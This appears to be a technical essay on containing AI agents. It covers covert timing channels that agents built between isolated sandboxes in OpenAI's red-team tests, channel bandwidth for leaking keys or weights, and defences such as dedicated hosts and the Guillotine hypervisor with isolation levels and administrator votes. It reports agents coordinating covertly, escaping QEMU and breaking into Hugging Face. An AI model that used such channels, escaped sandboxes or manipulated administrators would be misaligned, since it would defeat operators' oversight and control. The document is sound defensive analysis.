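People wrote the programs used in the GH200 experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents could build timing channels too. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it used its strongest models to attack the systems where it trains and evaluates new ones. These research systems are separate from the ones customers use, and the models in them may not have finished safety training.

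Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) gives details of the communication tests. The agents ran in separate microVMs on shared hosts, with no network connection between them and no shared files they could write to. OpenAI asked them to exchange made-up secrets. They found four kinds of channel:

- **CPU cache:** one agent's use of the cache changed how quickly another could read data.
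- **Storage:** one agent's writing slowed another's access to shared storage.
- **Processor time:** agents competed for the CPU in a shared container.
- **Certificate cache:** agents used a store of web security certificates in the system that provides OpenAI's offline copy of the web.

OpenAI gave the agents the infrastructure's source code, details of its configuration and documents describing possible weaknesses. In most of the tests, OpenAI also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol for using it. Even with this help, most of the channels were slow and hard for the agents to exploit.

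Researchers had already shown in 2017 that a similar cache channel between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud was fast enough to carry a remote login session. An agent can now do much of the work of building such a channel when asked, so an attacker who takes over an agent may no longer need expertise in processor design.

The tests are weak evidence of whether agents would do this without being asked. The July incident is better evidence. According to Redwood Research, agents noticed that others were running in parallel when they saw the paths of other users' downloads in Artifactory's cache. They then built a message board, which was far easier to use than a timing channel, so they had no reason to try anything harder. If an operator closes the easier routes, later agents may have a reason to try timing channels.

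In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Without such a route, a timing channel between two sandboxes is mainly useful for coordination.

### What fits through a slow channel

A channel of 8,500 bits per second, as calculated earlier, would leak keys and patient records in seconds but would take decades to leak a large model's weights. Errors lengthen these times slightly. About 61 bits of a 4,096-bit key would arrive wrong, and the key would be useless until the receiver corrected them. At the usable rate of 7,500 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 34 years instead of 30.

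The next table shows how much an operator gains by slowing the channel. It assumes 17 bits per token for the prompt.

| What the sender transmits | At 8,500 bits per second | At 85 bits per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 0.1 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | 1 second |
| A 4,096-bit key | 0.5 seconds | 48 seconds | 68 minutes |
| A prompt of 1,000 tokens | 2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 4.7 hours |
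| 1 TB of weights | 30 years | 3,000 years | 250,000 years |

A thief could steal weights faster by using many channels at once. With a sender and a receiver on each of 1,000 GPUs, he could divide the terabyte among them and finish in about 11 days. But each GPU would have to hold the weights and also run someone else's program, and large models usually fill whole GPUs. An intruder who controlled the software on 1,000 such machines would probably also have a faster way to copy the weights out.

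Keys and prompts are at much greater risk. A credential broker helps protect keys, because an agent can't send a key that never enters its sandbox. Prompts and files are harder to keep away from the agent, since it needs them for its work.

Slowing a timing channel does little to prevent agents from coordinating, because coordination takes so few bits. An agent that had found a gap in its sandbox could describe it in 300 characters, which would take 40 minutes to send at one bit per second. If one copy of a model is supposed to check another's work, a single bit might be enough to spoil the check. An operator who wants agents to work independently of each other therefore has to remove the channel.

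### Removing a channel or slowing it

To remove a channel, the operator has to prevent one workload from changing anything the other can observe. Some defences do this for one shared resource but leave channels through others open.

| Defence | Effect | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated host | Removes channels inside the machine | Storage, networks and services that several hosts share | Idle capacity |
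| Partitioned cache or counters | Removes contention for the part that is divided | Everything that remains shared, such as the memory bus | Less cache for each workload, or new hardware |
| Clearing state between workloads | Removes traces of the previous workload | Signals between workloads that run at the same time | Time lost at each switch |
| Fixed scheduling | Removes competition for processor time | Caches, unless the operator also clears or divides them | Unused time slots |
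| Coarser clocks | Slows a channel | The channel itself | Less accurate timing for every program |

Dedicated hosts are the simplest defence and the hardest to get wrong. One host per agent is too expensive for most services, but reserving hosts for groups of sandboxes costs much less. If an operator sorts its sandboxes into ten groups and fills each group's hosts one at a time, at most ten hosts are partly empty, or 1% of a fleet of 1,000. Sandboxes in the same group can still signal to one another, so grouping is better suited to separating customers than to isolating copies of a model that must work independently.

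A dedicated host also doesn't isolate services outside it. OpenAI's certificate cache was part of a supporting system, so agents on different hosts might have been able to use it the same way. The operator would have to remove such a service or give each group its own copy.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues recommend partitioning the GH200's counters. The counters come in eight groups of 32, so Nvidia could in principle give each of seven MIG partitions its own group. Each partition could then track 64 MB of CPU memory at a time, compared with 512 MB for the full set, which would probably slow programs that read a lot of CPU memory. Operators can't make this change because the hardware determines which counter covers which region.

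Some server CPUs let an operator divide the main cache, but into far fewer parts than the hundreds of sandboxes a host may hold. Partitioning can also be incomplete. On GPUs, MIG gives each partition its own cache banks, but *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite, found that some information still leaks between partitions when programs use memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier reads and writes have finished.

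Clearing works when workloads take turns and the operator knows everything that needs clearing. The GH200's counters are easy to miss because they keep their values after a program exits. In one test, a program used a page 128 times, exited, restarted and used the same page another 128 times. If another program had kept the GPU active in between, the page moved just as it would have after 256 uses in a single run. The driver resets the counters only when a program starts on an idle GPU, which may rarely happen when several tenants share one.

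Clearing the cache between workloads uses a larger share of the processor's time when workloads switch more often. If clearing takes one millisecond, an operator who switches after every 10 milliseconds of work loses about 9% of the processor's time, and one who switches after every 100 milliseconds loses about 1%. Each workload also starts slowly because the cache is empty. The switch should always take the same amount of time, because clearing can take longer when the previous workload has changed more data, and the next workload could measure the difference.

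Fixed scheduling gives each workload the processor at set times, whether or not its neighbours are busy. This is wasteful for agents, whose sandboxes spend much of their time waiting for the model's next command. If four sandboxes each get a quarter of a core's time and use a third of their share, two-thirds of the core is idle. An ordinary scheduler could fit up to 12 such sandboxes on it. An operator might accept this waste for a few sensitive evaluations but probably not for a whole coding service.

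Coarser clocks and random delays have less overhead but never close a channel completely, because a sender can repeat each bit until the noise averages out. If the noise is ten times as large as the delay that carries the signal, the receiver needs roughly 100 repetitions. That would slow a channel from 8,500 bits per second to 85, which is still enough to send a key in under a minute. A program may not even need a clock, since Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured the driver's delays by counting how many reads their program could make before a page moved.

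Operators can also watch for the contention. Existing GPU detectors rely on performance counters, which MIG keeps separate for each partition, so these detectors would probably miss a spy process in another partition. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest running detectors on the host, where they could monitor every partition.

With agents, an operator can look for attempts to use a timing channel as well as for the timing signal itself. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has added monitoring checks to detect models that try to collaborate. An agent has to run code to use a timing channel, so a monitor that reads its commands may detect that code even when the network traffic looks normal.

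## Hypervisors designed to hold an AI model

Dividing caches and clearing counters are fixes for hardware designed for workloads to share. Guillotine, a hypervisor that Mickens and colleagues proposed at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, would instead use new chips in which a model and its hypervisor share almost nothing. The proposal also covers the hypervisor's software, physical switches that can disconnect or destroy the machine, and laws that would require companies to run dangerous models this way.

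Mickens and colleagues treat the deployed model as the attacker. They worry most about a model that studies its hypervisor to find a weakness and one that keeps improving itself. Their trusted computing base consists of the chips, the hypervisor's software, the physical switches and a detector for misbehavior by the model. They trust the human administrators only in part, so important decisions require a vote.

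### Separate cores and memory

An ordinary hypervisor alternates with its guests on the same processor cores, leaving traces in the caches and other internal structures that a guest may be able to detect. Guillotine runs the model's software on model cores and the hypervisor on separate hypervisor cores, and each kind of core has its own caches and main memory. No wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so even a corrupted page table can't give the model access to it.

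Guillotine's hypervisor can pause a model core, read and change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or switch it off. While a core is paused, the hypervisor can also read and write the model's memory, so users would have to trust Guillotine's operators with their prompts. Confidential computing, by contrast, hides a workload's memory from the hypervisor.

The hypervisor also locks the model's executable code, so a model core can't add or change machine code. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from rewriting itself. But locking the code isn't enough to prevent that, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and input, which the processor treats as data. The lock would also stop a coding agent from compiling and running a program on a model core, so the agent's tool sandbox would have to run on other hardware.

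Mickens and colleagues published no prototype or measurements, but other researchers have tested the idea of separate cores. *Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) reviewed more than 30 processor flaws disclosed since 2018. Only two leaked data from one core to another in typical cloud conditions, and one of those leaked fewer than 10 bits per hour. AWS says in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that it already keeps customers from sharing cores or the caches closest to those cores. Guillotine would extend this separation to the hypervisor.

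Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues (2023), in *Quarantine*, moved most of the hypervisor's work to separate cores on an ordinary Linux machine. This stopped 24 of 27 known attacks of one major type on Intel processors. It slowed a test of basic operating-system functions by 11.2%, whereas Ubuntu's standard fixes for individual flaws made the same test take almost twice as long. The difference may be smaller on newer processors, but protecting a system with separate cores needn't slow it much.

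In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) came closer to Guillotine's hardware. Their design gives each cloud customer fixed cores and a fixed part of memory, and simple circuits keep the customer's software inside them. They built one prototype that enforces this separation and another only to measure speed. The second ran about as fast as a machine without a hypervisor.

These systems still share some hardware between cores. Castes and Baumann, for example, don't cover leaks through the last-level cache, which many cores share. Guillotine's separate caches would remove that channel. A model could still time the hypervisor's responses to its requests, and if some checks took longer than others, the delay would reveal something about the check.

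### Following one request to a GPU

In Guillotine, the GPU is a device outside the model cores. Software on a model core can use it only through a port, a channel that the hypervisor grants for one particular device. Each port has an address in a region of memory that both kinds of core can reach. Suppose the serving software needs the GPU to run the attention step for the next token:

1. The software writes its request in the shared region, naming the GPU program and the location of its input.
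2. It writes to the port's address, which sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. A filter limits the rate of interrupts so that a model can't overwhelm the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable. It can also log the request for the detector.
4. If the request passes, the hypervisor sends the command to the GPU.
5. The hypervisor puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.
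6. The software reads the result and prepares its next request.

The hypervisor should copy the request into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise, another model core could change the request between steps 3 and 4.

Storage and network requests also go through the hypervisor, so Guillotine forbids SR-IOV and similar direct access to devices. Such access speeds up cloud systems by letting a guest send data to its network card without involving the hypervisor, but the hypervisor then can't inspect the data. An IOMMU wouldn't replace that inspection, because it checks only memory addresses.

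Deciding what counts as reasonable is harder for a GPU than for a network card. GIFT's monitor has a clear rule, to keep different users' data apart, but the arithmetic that produces a harmful plan looks much like that for a harmless one. The GPU port could block an unapproved program or an attempt to read the wrong memory, while the network port is a better place to detect an attack on another company.

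### What becomes simpler than in a cloud hypervisor

Checking every device request is extra work, but Guillotine avoids several other jobs because each model has fixed cores and its own memory.

| Job | Cloud hypervisor | Guillotine |
|---|---|---|
| Separating memory | Maintains an extra set of page tables | Relies on separate wiring |
| Handling interrupts and errors | Often intercepts them for the guest | Leaves local ones to the model core |
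| Controlling sensitive instructions | Intercepts them in a special processor mode | Has none to intercept, because model cores can't affect the hypervisor |
| Sharing cores and memory | May schedule many guests | Leaves the model to manage its own share |
| Using devices | Often gives guests direct access | Checks every request |

The hypervisor would still need a driver to operate the GPU, and Mickens and colleagues don't explain where that driver would run. Running a driver as large as Nvidia's on the hypervisor cores would cancel much of the benefit of a simple hypervisor. The driver could instead run on a model core, with the hypervisor checking the low-level commands it produces, but someone would first have to work out which commands are safe.

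### The cost of checking every request

No one has measured Guillotine's speed, but a simple calculation shows that the delay depends on how many checks the software has to wait for. If a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token and starts 500 GPU programs in that time, and the software has to wait 5 microseconds for a check on each program, the checks add 2.5 milliseconds, or 12.5%, to each token. If the software instead submits all 500 programs as one unit, the single check adds only 5 microseconds.

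*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times to compare with the assumed 5 microseconds. Sending a signal from one virtual machine to another and back took 9.9 microseconds with the paper's own fast method and 38.5 microseconds with an existing method that goes through the host. Neither figure includes the time needed to examine a request. The table applies these times to the same 20-millisecond step.

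| Time per request | 500 separate requests | One combined request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds (assumed) | 2.5 ms, or 12.5% | 0.005 ms, or 0.025% |
| 9.9 microseconds (Airlock's fast signal) | 5 ms, or 25% | 0.01 ms, or 0.05% |
| 38.5 microseconds (signal through the host) | 19 ms, or 96% | 0.04 ms, or 0.2% |

The actual overhead of separate requests could be lower, because the hypervisor could check one request while the GPU worked on an earlier one, as GIFT's monitor does.

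Combining requests has a drawback for Guillotine. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be able to inspect and change a model's intermediate values, for example to stop an answer when dangerous patterns appear in them. If the GPU runs a whole step as one unit, the hypervisor can intervene only before or after it. An operator might therefore combine requests in ordinary use and separate them when the detector reports something suspicious.

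### Six isolation levels and a vote

Guillotine has six isolation levels, which Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* calls extreme.

| Level | What happens | How to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks | – |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more records | Lift the restrictions |
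| 3. Severed | The model loses every port, but its cores stay on for examination | Restore the ports |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The system damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Build a new installation |

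The third level is probably the most useful in an investigation. The model can't contact anyone, but administrators can still read its memory and give it simulated replies to see how it responds. Switching off the power would erase much of that evidence. The last level destroys the local copy of the model, which wouldn't help if the model had already copied its weights elsewhere.

Seven administrators control the isolation levels from a separate console. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but only three to tighten it. If a model persuaded five administrators, they could release it and the other two couldn't stop them. If it persuaded only four, the other three could still tighten its isolation.

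If a model had a 10% chance of persuading each administrator, and their decisions were independent, its chance of persuading at least five would be about one in 5,700. But administrators talk to one another and may hear the same argument, so the risk could be much higher. The rule also lets any three administrators shut down a model and then block the vote to restart it. As Mickens and colleagues describe it, three votes would even be enough to destroy the data centre. Requiring more votes for the two levels that cause permanent damage would be safer.

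The hypervisor can tighten the isolation without a vote but can't relax it. It also goes offline if an internal check fails or if it stops receiving regular signals from the console. Attackers therefore don't get the repeated tries that automatic restarts allow, but the hypervisor also shuts down for some harmless faults.

### Proving that the hypervisor works

Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove the hypervisor's software correct. They cite seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor, as evidence that this is possible. seL4's developers wrote a precise description of how it should behave and used a computer-checked proof to show that the code matches that description. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the proofs also cover the compiled program, access control and the flow of information between programs.

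*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives seL4's size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It adds that seL4 leaves complex jobs such as memory management to programs outside the kernel, which the proof doesn't cover. Those programs can still have bugs, even though a verified kernel can keep them isolated from each other.

AWS has since applied the method to a commercial cloud with its Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Saidi, the engine mediates all access to virtual machines' memory, registers and devices on servers with Graviton5 processors. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) reported that the proof had about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues later reported about 330,000. The proof covers the core functions for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and shows that one machine can't read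 or change another's private data. It assumes that the processor and the compiler work correctly.

The proof doesn't yet cover device management or the interrupt controller, although AWS plans to add both. A Guillotine hypervisor would depend heavily on those parts, because the model reaches everything outside its cores through devices and interrupts. Its simpler design might make them easier to verify. Even then, a proof could show that the hypervisor checks every request, but not that the check makes good decisions.

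Labour may become less of an obstacle to formal verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to verify xv6, a simple teaching operating system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a lightweight hypervisor and operating system for AI work could be formally verified.

A good proof would also reduce the need for secrecy. Mickens and colleagues want to hide the hypervisor's details from the model, but they also want regulations to include formal specifications for such hypervisors. A model could read those specifications or encounter them in its training data, so the hypervisor has to be secure against an attacker who knows how it works.

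### Prototypes in 2026

Airlock, a working system with a similar separation, runs an agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The agent's machine has only two routes out, one for files and one for network connections, and the supervisor serves both. Even if the agent takes over its kernel, it still has to ask the supervisor to open a connection. The supervisor holds the real passwords and keys and gives the agent fake ones.

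Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock on 12 kinds of agent task. The average task took 91.4 seconds, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds it took when the agent and supervisor shared a virtual machine. The connection between the agent's machine and the supervisor's carried 51–70% less data per second than the ordinary connection it replaced. This had a limited effect on task time because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

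Airlock can also send its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has stored a record of it. This raised the average task time to 95 seconds, but an agent that later broke into the supervisor couldn't erase the record of how it had connected.

These results are estimates because no commercial processor yet supported the Arm technology that Airlock uses, so the researchers imitated it on a small development board. Airlock also leaves some covert channels open. The agent's machine still contacts the host in a few situations and could encode data in those contacts. The two may also compete for shared hardware, which could create another channel.

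The more important difference is that Airlock doesn't hold the model. In the tests, the agent called an OpenAI model over the internet, so Airlock confined the harness and tools while the weights and GPUs stayed elsewhere. The results therefore provide little evidence about the overhead of checking GPU requests, but they show that an operator can put strong checks around an agent's tools without slowing the agent much.

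Nvidia is building a similar commercial system called Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic (Nvidia, 2026). All traffic between the agent's server and its model passes through this processor, where Sentry decrypts and checks it. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's environment and, according to Nvidia, can contain an agent within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry requires supported hardware. Like Guillotine, Sentry runs on a separate processor, but it monitors the path between agent and model rather than the model's own computation.

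Guillotine's legal layer would require the most dangerous models to run on Guillotine and let regulators check this remotely by attestation as well as in person. Under this proposal by Mickens and colleagues, companies that complied would face less legal liability if something still went wrong. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) worked on this layer in *KNOX*, a system that gives regulators signed records of an agent's actions and the rules it ran under, without revealing the model's weights. They report an overhead of less than 1% for attestation on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. However, KNOX assumes that the model comes from a trusted source and that an attacker misleads it through outside text, so it doesn't address Guillotine's main threat, a malicious model.

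### The case for building it now

Guillotine's hardware design is its strongest idea and the main obstacle to using it. *Governed MCP* (2026) says Guillotine could run on existing processors with virtualisation support, but those processors don't have the separate memory and control wiring that the design requires. A chip maker would have to design a new processor for what might be a small market. Operators can copy parts of the design sooner by giving the hypervisor its own cores or putting the monitor on a separate machine.

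The detector is a bigger gap, because Mickens and colleagues trust it completely but don't specify how it works. They suggest several existing methods, such as filtering the model's output or changing its internal values. On a service with ten million requests a day, a detector that raised one false alarm per million requests would raise ten a day, too many for each one to take the model offline. A less sensitive detector would probably miss more real attacks.

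Mickens and colleagues anticipate that the model might manipulate administrators and hardware technicians, and protect against this with votes and inspections. But the model also has to give ordinary users useful answers, and it could persuade one of them to run a harmful program on an unprotected computer. The ports would carry that program as part of a normal answer unless the detector recognised it.

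Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is speculative, because the models they fear did not exist when they wrote. They still argue for acting early, comparing AI with climate change and social media, where people identified the dangers long before anyone did much about them. The time needed to design new chips strengthens this argument, because engineers who wait until a model can break every ordinary hypervisor may need several more years to produce hardware that could hold it.

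Events in 2026 support part of the case for such hypervisors. An agent escaped from QEMU through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI's agents built cache channels when asked, so attacks on the hypervisor and processor are no longer only theoretical. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a package service that OpenAI had allowed them to use. Guillotine would have sent that traffic through a port, but this would have helped only if the hypervisor had recognised the requests as an attack. For most operators, removing such routes is cheaper and more urgent than separating processor cores.
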